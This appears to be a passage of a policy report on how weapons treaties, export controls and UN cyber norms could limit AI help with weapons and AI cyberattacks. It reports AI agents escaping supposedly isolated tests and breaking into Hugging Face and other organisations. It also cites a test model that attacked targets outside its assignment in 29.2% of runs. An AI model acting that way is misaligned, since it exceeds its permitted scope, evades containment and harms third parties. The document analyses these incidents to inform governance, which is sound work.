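The BWC's parties have already had to choose between interpreting the treaty and amending it. Article I does not mention using biological weapons, and in 1996 Iran proposed an amendment to add the word "use". The parties never adopted it. Instead, the review conference that year declared that any use would violate Article I, and governments have since treated the question as settled.

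A similar declaration could say that "assist" in Article III covers help to individuals, and that the duty to prevent in Article IV applies to AI services that a company offers from a party's territory to people abroad. The first point should be easy to agree on, because the UN's summary is already written on that assumption. The second would give the United States and China new responsibilities for their largest technology companies, and either could refuse. If either did, the parties could still declare that the treaty covers biological agents designed with AI. Everyone could accept that because it is already true, but it would change very little.

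The parties could agree on national measures that require more of developers without settling the legal argument. The October 2025 draft already says that states should take measures at home to prevent the intentional misuse of biology through emerging technologies. The intention here is the misuser's, so the sentence could support rules for a developer that meant no harm. A review conference could add examples, such as tests for dangerous biological help before a model's release, or the screening of DNA orders that DiNanno mentioned. The parties would probably insist on "should" and on a reference to national circumstances, as they did in the draft. That wording would let governments do nothing, but it would give any that wanted to regulate an agreed text to cite.

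Of the three options, only an amendment could create a clear legal prohibition, but it is hardly realistic. A single vote against an amendment to the CWC would defeat it. An amendment to the BWC would bind only the states that accepted it, so a country could exempt its AI companies by doing nothing. Amending either treaty would also reopen it, and some governments might like to weaken other provisions.

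The BWC works by consensus, so the feasible choice for 2027 is a declaration that combines a modest interpretation with recommended national measures, and even that needs Russia and Iran to agree. The CWC's parties have more room because they can vote. In 2021 they declared by 85 votes to 10, with Russia opposed, that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is not legitimate law enforcement. They did this at an annual conference, so they could adopt an understanding about AI without waiting for their next review in 2028. An interpretation that some parties reject carries less legal weight, but it shows companies and courts what most governments think the treaty means.

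Agreement is easier under the CWC, but that treaty covers the less dangerous of the two kinds of weapon, since a chemical attack cannot spread between countries as a disease can. A decision by the CWC's parties could not bind anyone under the BWC, but it would give the BWC's parties tested wording that many of the same governments would have voted for. Governments that do not want to wait can also act through the Australia Group or rely on the duties that Security Council Resolution 1540 already imposes on every state.

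## Can export-control groups limit AI help with weapons?

Export-control groups are an attractive place to write a limit on uplift because they revise long technical lists almost annually, while parties to the biological and chemical weapons treaties can argue over a few words for years. But export controls apply when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, and a would-be poisoner may live in the same country as the company whose model helps him. The groups also cannot recall a model once its developer has put it on the internet.

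### How the four regimes work

| Regime | Subject | Members | China | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the European Union | No | No | Since 2018 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and technology with military uses | 42 countries | No | Yes | Since 2017 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 countries | No | Yes | Since 2016 |
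| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material and equipment | 48 countries | Since 2004 | Yes | No |

All four regimes are informal and decide by consensus, even on small matters. In 2018 the British chair of Wassenaar had to negotiate a consensus on the public statement about the year's work, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Meeting, 5-6 December 2018* (2018). New members also need the consent of all existing members. Because each government makes its own licensing decisions, two members can give the same customer opposite answers.

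The lists have influence beyond the groups' members because other countries copy them. In 2025, Albania and Montenegro formally promised to follow the Australia Group's rules, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015 (Australia Group, 2026).

A typical export-control list entry describes a physical object. For example, the Australia Group lists certain fermenters, which are laboratory vessels for growing microbes, if they hold at least 20 litres. The exporter can check the volume on the specification sheet.

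The lists also cover "technology", which the regimes define as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. It can be documents or technical assistance, such as instruction and advice. An engineer who explains by telephone how to produce a listed item may therefore need a licence. The definition excludes basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

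Under catch-all clauses, an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, or its government has told it, that the buyer intends to use the item in a weapons programme. Like the general purpose criterion in the weapons treaties, a catch-all depends on purpose, but it also requires the exporter to know something about a particular customer. An AI company with millions of users usually knows very little about any of them.

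Participants in the Australia Group's June meeting discussed AI's benefits and risks, but the chair's statement mentions no control-list entry for it. A government that wanted one would have to decide whether to list models, specialised tools or models' answers.

### Listing model weights

One possible entry would cover the weights of any model that gives more than a set amount of help with a weapon. The developer would then need a licence to send the weights abroad or store them in a foreign data centre.

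Besides a threshold, the members would have to agree on who runs the test and which version of the model to test, since a user may be able to remove its safeguards. Agreeing on a test is much harder than agreeing on a fermenter's volume. Trials with volunteers are too slow to repeat for every release. Written tests are quicker, but a model's score can depend on how the tester phrases the questions.

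The United States avoided these problems in January 2025 by measuring the computation used to train a model. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, warned that AI could give non-experts instructions and troubleshooting for chemical or biological weapons. But the control entry it created, 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the Bureau believed that none yet met the criteria, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

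Developers can count the operations used to train a model, but the total is a poor guide to biological danger, because a small specialised model may be more capable in biology than a large general one. A 2023 American executive order therefore set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models.

The rule required a licence for every destination, and the Bureau would normally have refused licences for destinations outside a list of 18 close partners. But the rule placed no new limits on access over the internet, which is how most people use closed models, so a novice abroad could have kept asking a model for help with weapons. The control was better suited to keeping a rival state from obtaining the model itself than to preventing uplift.

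### Weights that anyone can download

The Bureau also exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Closed models less powerful than the strongest published one were exempt too, since there is little point in withholding a model when anyone can download a stronger one. But the second exemption would have let one developer, perhaps in a country with no such rule, raise the threshold for everyone. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer operations would have been removed from the control list.

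Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in May 2026 American government evaluators found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. In July they judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If the lag is similar for help with weapons, export controls on closed weights would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by roughly half a year. Governments could use that time to improve their defences, but it would fall far short of the prohibition campaigners want.

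Governments could drop the exemption for published weights, because posting a file online makes it available abroad. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to post the source code of strong encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this violated free speech, and the government relaxed the rules the next year. American rules still control certain files for making guns, even after someone has posted them. Governments could treat dangerous weights the same way, although an American rule would probably face a free-speech challenge. Such rules would bind only developers within reach of the governments that adopted them, and they would have to prevent publication, because no licence can recover copies already downloaded.

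The American control on weights never operated in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had only begun to repeal it.

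The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the replacement removes the entry on weights and focuses on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The United States could still propose a control on weights to one of the regimes, but its partners would reasonably ask why it had abandoned its own control.

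### Listing biological design tools and their data

A narrower entry could cover biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures. They can propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) warned that the tools that speed up drug and vaccine discovery could also help someone create new pathogens or get around existing countermeasures.

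Adding AI biological design tools to its control list would be a fairly small step for the Australia Group. In 2021 its members agreed to control software for DNA-making machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A design tool does part of the same job without the machine. Members could define the new entry by function, for example as tools designed to make a listed virus spread more easily or evade vaccines.

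However, a tool that predicts which mutations will help a virus evade immunity can also help a vaccine maker prepare for next year's strain. Academic groups develop many of these tools and publish the code and weights with their papers, which would put the tools in the public domain.

Wassenaar's members had trouble defining software by its function when they added "intrusion software" to their list in 2013 (see the reference article *Wassenaar Arrangement*). Security researchers complained that the wording could cover the tools and exchanges they relied on to find and report flaws. The members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the American version did not take effect until 2022.

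Listing training data may be easier. The most worrying data show how changes in a virus affect its ability to spread or evade immunity. Relatively few laboratories produce such data, and a regime could define the data by the virus and the property measured. Since January 2025, the United States has required export licences for certain laboratory instruments, partly because they generate data suitable for training biological models. But scientists normally publish their results, and the public-domain exclusion would apply as soon as they did. Members could ask journals and public databases to withhold the most dangerous data, although this would restrict publication more than exports.

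An export-control entry for design tools would also leave domestic sales uncovered. The White House's November 2026 policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). A July 2026 American policy on dangerous biological research also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country or other entity of concern. If the United States controlled exports of design tools without changing these policies, a company might need a licence to send a tool to a vaccine institute in Brazil but not to sell it to an unknown buyer in Ohio.

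### Treating an answer as an export

The version closest to the Global Call's wording would treat a dangerous answer as a transfer of technology. A model that explains how to produce a listed toxin provides a kind of information that the regimes already control. A scientist who emailed the same explanation to a foreigner might need a licence.

The United States tried a broader control in June 2026 because of concerns about hacking. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

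Two weeks later the department exempted trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no review was required.

The order's legality is doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the Bureau did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the user never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to say that the company has released them.

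The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But under American rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to the source code. According to the essay, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should count for more.

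Treating each answer as technology would avoid this problem, because the user plainly receives the answer. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised this theory as a possibility, but the order did not rely on it. Even under that theory, much of what a chatbot can explain about toxins comes from published sources, which the definition of technology excludes, and it is unclear whether a tailored explanation built from public facts also counts as public.

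Licensing officials also could not review every conversation. A workable rule would grant a general licence to any provider that met certain conditions, such as tested safeguards against weapons requests. Fable's return suggests that governments can use licensing to obtain safeguards. These would also protect people at home if the company ran the same version everywhere, but the rule would not stop it from removing them for domestic customers. The rule would also miss anyone running a downloaded model on his own computer, since the answer would come from his own machine.

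### Russia's veto and the groups forming around it

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the natural regime for general AI models because its control lists already cover computers and software. It replaced COCOM, the West's Cold War embargo group, when COCOM's members were trying to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia joined the new regime and can now block additions to its lists because decisions require consensus.

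WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the European Commission responded in September 2025 by updating the EU's own list with items that Russia had blocked. The new categories include quantum technology, chip-making equipment and advanced computing circuits. Several American allies had already adopted similar national controls, and since 2024 the United States has waived some licences for countries that do so. Wassenaar members can still reach some agreements. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that they updated their lists again in December 2025.

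On 15 November 2026 ten members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The official text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sets out a common understanding of "sensitive technologies", including software and knowledge whose illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage. Model weights would easily fit this description. The signatories also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including one on security and resilience.

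The declaration contains no control list, licensing duty or prohibition, and it does not mention biological or chemical weapons. It mainly aims to keep technology and infrastructure out of hostile hands, so the signatories would have to adopt a new purpose to write a rule on what information models may give users. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism of the initiative as non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. When the United States repealed the AI rule four days after the declaration, it also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, two of the countries that had just signed.

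The declaration's membership is more promising because it includes Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to none of the four regimes. The American official who convened the meeting expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). But China is outside the group, and a Chinese spokesperson responded that her country opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

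### Resolution 1540

Unlike the regimes' lists, Security Council Resolution 1540 binds China. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, a few months after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and any assistance to such attempts. States must also give no support themselves and keep effective controls over related materials, including export controls.

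These duties fill two gaps in the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that used its own model to advise a terrorist group would clearly violate the resolution, even if the convention bans assistance only to states. A company that knowingly gave such a group the same advice should be committing a crime in every country. But neither duty is likely to cover a company that releases a general model without knowing who will misuse it.

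The duty to control related materials might cover such a release. The resolution defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for such weapons and that are on national control lists or covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements". If the Australia Group listed design tools or pathogen data, its members could argue that every state must control them.

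This argument has two weaknesses. First, the resolution requires "appropriate" controls, and each government decides what is appropriate. Second, China could reply that an arrangement it never joined cannot define its duties. In 2004 India and several other governments objected that the Council was legislating for the rest of the UN. Extending the resolution to AI through a supplier group's list would revive that objection.

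Enforcement is weak too. A committee of the Council's 15 members, with a small group of experts, collects national reports and records which laws each country has passed. It doesn't inspect anyone or impose penalties, and many poorer countries have few officials to control exports, even of physical goods. The committee, whose mandate now runs until 2032, could start by asking governments to report what they do about AI tools, which would not require a new resolution. Any of the five permanent members could veto a resolution that named AI.

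### A rule written by suppliers

Of the four regimes, the Australia Group is the best place for a limit on AI help with weapons. It already deals with biological and chemical weapons, its technical experts meet regularly, and Russia is not a member and so cannot block a decision. At an annual meeting, its members could agree to add specialised tools or unpublished data to the group's control lists. Licensing offices already enforce those lists and could apply the new entry once each country had updated its regulations. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* argues that the group should make its work on AI a priority. The group could probably finish such an entry before the parties to the biological weapons treaty agree on what "assist" means.

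China's absence is the main weakness, since its companies could keep publishing the kinds of models that the group's members restrict. China has the legal means to act, as it already controls exports of biological and chemical goods and has restricted exports of some algorithms since 2020. There is also some common ground on the aim. After unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, NTI's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) called for cooperation to keep non-state actors from misusing modern biology. Beijing could copy a narrow control-list entry on pathogen data into its own law without joining any group, but it would be less likely to do so if the entry came from a group formed to keep technology away from China.

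Many developing countries have long regarded the Australia Group as a cartel that withholds equipment they need for medicine and industry. They point out that members of the biological treaty promised the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes. In 2021 China won a General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on this exchange, over the opposition of most Western governments. AI is likely to make the dispute worse, because a general-purpose model has many more peaceful uses than a fermenter. Even American allies are uneasy about depending on Washington's permission. At a G7 lunch in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that an American power to switch off AI overnight would harm both the economies that build on it and the American companies.

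This suspicion is reasonable, because export controls normally treat countries differently and a limit on AI help with weapons doesn't have to. A chatbot that refuses to help with a pathogen should refuse in both Paris and Lagos, and a vetted vaccine laboratory should get access in either city. The Australia Group could write an entry that applies the same conditions to every country, based on who the customer is and what safeguards it has. This would suit design tools and unpublished data, which have identifiable buyers and relatively few suppliers.

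Export licences are a poor way to regulate general chatbots because many users are anonymous and many live in the company's own country. The United States and China would have to pass domestic laws requiring safeguards for every user. A supplier group can suggest wording for these laws but cannot make either country adopt it.

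## Can UN rules on state conduct in cyberspace cover attacks by AI?

The UN General Assembly has endorsed norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and since 2026 a permanent UN body has met to discuss them. The norms concern what governments do and what they knowingly allow, so they are poorly suited to cases where a company's AI agents break into someone else's computers during a test, as happened several times in 2026.

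### How states agreed on the norms

Russia first raised the subject in the General Assembly in 1998. UN documents call computers and networks information and communications technologies, or ICTs. From 2004 the Assembly convened six successive Groups of Governmental Experts. Each had between 15 and 25 member states and had to decide by consensus. The first group could not agree on a report, but a later one accepted in 2013 that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace.

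In 2015 a group of 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the Assembly endorsed. The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* summarises several of them. States should not attack critical infrastructure or other countries' computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. They should also respond to requests for help and report software flaws responsibly.

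The next group broke down in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. Western experts wanted the report to confirm that both apply to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war.

In 2018, forum shopping by Russia and the United States led the General Assembly to create two bodies with nearly the same task. Russia sponsored an Open-Ended Working Group that any UN member could join, and 119 states voted for it. The United States backed another expert group, which won 138 votes. At least 64 states must have voted for both. The two bodies could have produced rival rules, but in 2021 each reaffirmed the same 11 norms. Agreement was fairly easy because the norms were voluntary and the main powers had already accepted them.

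A second working group met from 2021 to 2025 and spent much of its time on what should replace it. Meyer (2026) writes in *Global Cyber Security*, a paper for the ICT4Peace foundation, that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced the work on norms. In July 2025 the group nonetheless agreed by consensus on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It holds a plenary each year and a review conference every five years, and two thematic groups meet in between for more technical discussion.

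The mechanism inherited the old disagreement along with the norms. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, some states think the existing framework only needs to be put into practice, while others want new binding obligations. Russia is in the second group. Because the mechanism decides by consensus, either side can block the other.

### The mechanism's first year

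The March 2026 organisational session ended without an agenda. The United States had reserved its position and wanted the July plenary to adopt its own agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The plenary met in New York from 20 to 24 July and adopted a two-year agenda. Many delegations talked about AI.

Most of them described AI as a tool for attackers. States called it a force multiplier that speeds up attacks and lets people with few resources carry them out, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the EU's delegate said that attackers were using new models to exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker has had no time to fix, almost as soon as they were discovered. The Dutch delegate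 added that agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, was accelerating such threats, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross warned of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation.

On 20 July, the day the session opened, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into another company's systems during a test.

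Delegations disagreed about how far the mechanism should go into AI. New Zealand said the mechanism should only build a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity, because other UN processes were already dealing with AI governance. The digital rights group Access Now, in its *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, also opposed duplication, but wanted states to recognise that AI tools have serious security flaws of their own. China wanted more, and *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for global standards for testing how risky large AI models are. Such standards would be rules about products, and so closer to a behaviour red line than anything in the EU's or Australia's statement.

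The plenary left the detailed work to the thematic groups, which UNODA scheduled for 7 to 11 December. Australia and Egypt were to lead the group on new threats and technological developments affecting critical infrastructure, a topic that could include AI agents. Its meetings are informal, so it can only make recommendations. The mechanism's chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and could pass ideas between the two.

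In October the dispute over a treaty resumed in the General Assembly's First Committee. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, Russia introduced a draft resolution favouring a binding treaty based on national sovereignty. France accused Russia of violating the principles it advocated there, and Ukraine said that Moscow was trying to control the mechanism from outside because it could not do so from inside. Russia called the draft's wording neutral. The dispute did not concern what AI companies may build.

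### What the red line would forbid

The Global Call's red line on cyberattack would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists three cases that it should cover at minimum:

- AI that lets novices trick people into giving up their login details on a mass scale
- agents that carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended critical infrastructure by themselves
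- AI that finds and exploits unknown flaws consistently faster than defenders can fix them

The wording leaves two problems for negotiators. "Release" normally means a decision to publish or sell something, so a company could argue that agents which escaped from a test were never released. Negotiators could close this gap by also prohibiting loss of control. The third case is harder because it depends on the defenders as much as on the model. A bank that repairs its software within hours might be safe from a model that could ruin a hospital still running old machines, so regulators would have to decide which defenders to use as the standard.

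Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the second case is no longer remote. The institute reported in May 2026 that models were improving on its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. In September The Next Web described the institute's tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

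The exercise was a simulation, so the percentages depend on the scenario the testers built. Customers would not get the model without safeguards, but developers run many tests at once on models in much the same condition. If the runs were independent, ten runs would include at least one such attack about 97% of the time with Astra and about 48% of the time with the older model.

Four of the 11 norms come closest to the proposed red line.

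| Norm | What states agreed | Where it falls short of the red line |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Not to carry out or knowingly support unlawful activity that intentionally damages it | Covers states' own attacks, not a company's product |
| Emergency response teams | Not to harm other states' teams, or use their own teams to attack | Protects one kind of target |
| Territory | Not to knowingly allow its use for internationally wrongful acts | Applies only once the state knows |
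| Malicious tools | To seek to prevent their spread | Closest match, but "seek" asks for very little, and a general AI model is not plainly a malicious tool |

The red line concerns the decision to release a dangerous system, which comes before any attack of the kind the first three norms address. Only the norm on malicious tools applies that early, and it fits an agent trained specifically to break into power stations much better than a commercial model that can also attack networks.

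### When a company's agents get out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Another case that year involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

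Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so American law could deal with most of that case. An intrusion from abroad into a public health insurer is much closer to what the norms are about. Suppose, to simplify, that an American company tests its agents on a network it believes to be closed. Without instructions from anyone, the agents get out, enter another country's health insurance system and disrupt payments for two days.

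**Whose act is it?** The agents are not legal persons, so the intrusion could only be the act of the company or the United States. The company ran the test and is the obvious defendant in a national court. As with models that help weapon makers, its conduct would not normally count as the government's unless officials had directed the test. The UK AI Security Institute, however, is part of a government department, so if agents escaped from one of its evaluations, the intrusion would be an act of the British state even if nobody intended it. Governments that test dangerous models themselves therefore take on a legal risk that they would avoid by leaving the testing to companies.

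A government could also become responsible for an act by adopting it as its own afterwards. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran partly because Iran's leaders had endorsed what the militants did. If American intelligence agencies kept and used data that the escaped agents had taken, the insurer's government might similarly argue that the United States was responsible.

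**Did the host state "knowingly" allow it?** In 1949 the same court found that Albania must have known about the mines that damaged two British warships in its waters in the Corfu Channel, because nobody could have laid them without its coastal lookouts noticing. Courts can therefore infer knowledge from circumstances. But governments do not usually watch every company's servers as closely as Albania watched its coast. The UN's experts said in 2021 that, under the norm, a state should take reasonable steps to deal with wrongful activity if it is aware of it or receives notice of it in good faith. They did not expect states to monitor everything on their territory.

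On that reading, the United States would not have broken the norm the first time. The norm works best against attacks that last long enough for the victim to notice them, notify the host government and wait for it to act. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to conclude that its agents were probably responsible. A government that learned of the attack at that point could have investigated it but not stopped it.

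Repeated failures weaken this defence. After several public disclosures, Washington knows that such tests sometimes fail. That is not knowledge of any particular attack, but if a company had repeated failures and the government let it carry on with the same arrangements, "knowingly" would be a fair description. Lawyers for the company or the government could also argue that the norm refers to internationally wrongful acts, which strictly speaking only states and international organisations can commit, and that the intruder here was a private company. The 2021 experts did apply the norm to non-state actors, so this objection is technical, but a government that wanted to escape criticism would use it.

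**What remedy exists?** The injured government could ask Washington for help, since another of the norms says states should help when someone attacks critical infrastructure. It could send the request through the UN's directory of contact points, which lists officials in each country to reach in an emergency. It could also name the culprit publicly, as Tonga did in 2026 when it joined Australia and New Zealand in blaming an affiliate of a known criminal group for a ransomware attack on Tonga's health system. A stronger government can impose sanctions, as the EU did in July against people and firms it accused of supporting Russian cyberattacks. But none of the norms entitles the victim to compensation, and no UN body would judge the complaint.

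Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is normally the hardest part of enforcing the norms. It was easier in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases because the companies kept records and disclosed what had happened. The norms do not require a company or its government to do so. A less honest developer could say nothing, and an intruder that leaves few traces might never be identified.

Escaped agents also give governments a new way to deny responsibility for attacks. The EU's delegate complained in July that governments use private hackers as proxies and then deny responsibility. A government that wanted to disrupt a rival's power grid could have a friendly company do it with AI agents, then claim that the agents had escaped during a failed experiment. Investigators would have to use records that the company controls to show that somebody had instructed the agents to attack.

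### What the cybercrime convention could add

The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi the following October. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Unlike the norms, it binds the states that join it, and it covers crimes by people and companies, so it fills part of the gap the norms leave.

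Parties to the convention must make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and without permission, or to interfere with data or systems. They must also criminalise making or distributing programs designed mainly for such crimes, if the maker intends someone to commit them. They must make companies liable for taking part, help one another collect electronic evidence, and run a 24-hour contact point. The insurer's government could formally request the company's records, and the company's home state, if it belonged to the convention, would need a legal reason to refuse.

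The difficulty is that these crimes require intent, as do the crimes that the chemical weapons treaty requires states to punish. A criminal who directs an AI agent at a hospital intends the intrusion, but nobody at a careless company intends its escaped agents to enter the insurer's system. A prosecutor would probably have to show that someone knew the agents would escape. The offence of distributing criminal programs is similarly limited, because a general model is not designed mainly for crime.

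Membership is also a problem, because the United States did not sign the UN convention in Hanoi. The United States and Australia both belong to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which covers similar crimes, so they can already cooperate in a case like Medicare's. The UN convention's advantage is that China and Russia signed it, while both stayed out of the Budapest Convention.

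A protocol could make the convention more useful. When the Assembly adopted the convention, it instructed the negotiating committee to continue with a supplementary protocol on additional crimes. Governments could propose an offence of recklessly releasing, or failing to contain, an AI agent capable of attacking critical infrastructure. If the committee cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds vote, so a single government could not block the text, whereas it could in the Global Mechanism.

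Such a protocol would have opponents beyond the AI industry. Security researchers could object, as they did to Wassenaar's entry on intrusion software, that a vague offence might expose a university group to prosecution for publishing a testing tool. Human rights organisations already object that the convention gives governments wide powers to collect data on their critics. Criminal law also normally applies after the damage is done, although the prospect of prosecution might persuade executives to spend more on containment.

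### A poor model for urgent prohibitions

The cyber norms show that rival powers can agree on standards of conduct and keep agreeing while their relations get worse. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the July plenary that ICT security stood out in her portfolio because states regularly reached consensus on it. The Indian Express columnist, a defence and technology adviser, argues that even without enforcement, norms build habits of consultation and a common language, and that consensus depends on the main adversaries taking part.

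Compliance with the norms is much less impressive. Iran told the July session that it had suffered more than 100 cyberattacks a day during the American and Israeli military operations of February 2026. Whether or not that figure is accurate, the EU accused Russia of similar conduct at the same meeting, and China's position paper says that states have openly broken the taboo on cyber warfare. All of these governments, or their allies, had endorsed the norm on critical infrastructure. Pakistan asked for clear commitments not to attack health care, energy and water in peace or war, although the norms had already covered much of this for more than a decade.

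The pace is even harder to defend as a model for AI. The experts took 11 years to produce the norms and another six to explain them. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that, by METR's measure, the length of software tasks that leading models can reliably complete doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold between annual plenaries. EU Cyber Direct adds that a permanent body lacks the deadlines that forced earlier groups to compromise in their last days.

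The mechanism includes every country with a leading AI developer, since all of them belong to the UN. Its mandate covers threats from new technology, and its members may develop new norms. However, it has no inspectors, and its access to expertise is uncertain. EU Cyber Direct reports that in the first round of accreditation, states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Western governments use this power too. Estonia, with the EU's support, objected to a Russian security company that it accused of helping Moscow's operations. One government could therefore keep an AI developer out of the plenary, even if the discussion was about that developer's agents.

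A prohibition on releasing dangerous agents is therefore unlikely to come from the mechanism. It would need the consent of the United States, where the best-known incidents began, and of Russia, which is insisting on a broader treaty. The members could more easily explain how the existing norms apply to AI developers, much as the experts explained each norm in 2021. They might agree that a government that knows a company's tests have failed should require better containment before the next test, and that the norm on malicious tools covers agents built to attack. A twelfth norm is also conceivable, since Armenia said in July that states could develop additional voluntary norms over time.

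The most promising step, though a smaller one, is for a developer's government to notify the affected country through the directory of contact points when the developer finds that its agents have entered a foreign system. Russia could support this without giving up its demand for a treaty. It spoke in July about the need to improve the directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). EU Cyber Direct considers a working directory one of the mechanism's most plausible achievements. Notice would not stop an agent, but it would give the victim a chance to repair the damage and make it harder for the developer's government to claim ignorance if the same thing happened again.

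## Who would have to agree to limits on self-replicating AI and superintelligence?

No treaty body has a mandate to decide whether an AI system may copy itself or design its own successor, or to govern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Campaigners often look to the UN for such rules because a failure could harm every country. But only a handful of companies could cross these lines soon, most of them in the United States and China, and the United States rejects any global regulator. The two governments have opened their own dialogue, but by the end of November 2026 it had set no public limit on what companies may build.

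### What the proposals would forbid

The oldest of the main proposals comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no system "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers an AI that builds new systems of similar or greater ability.

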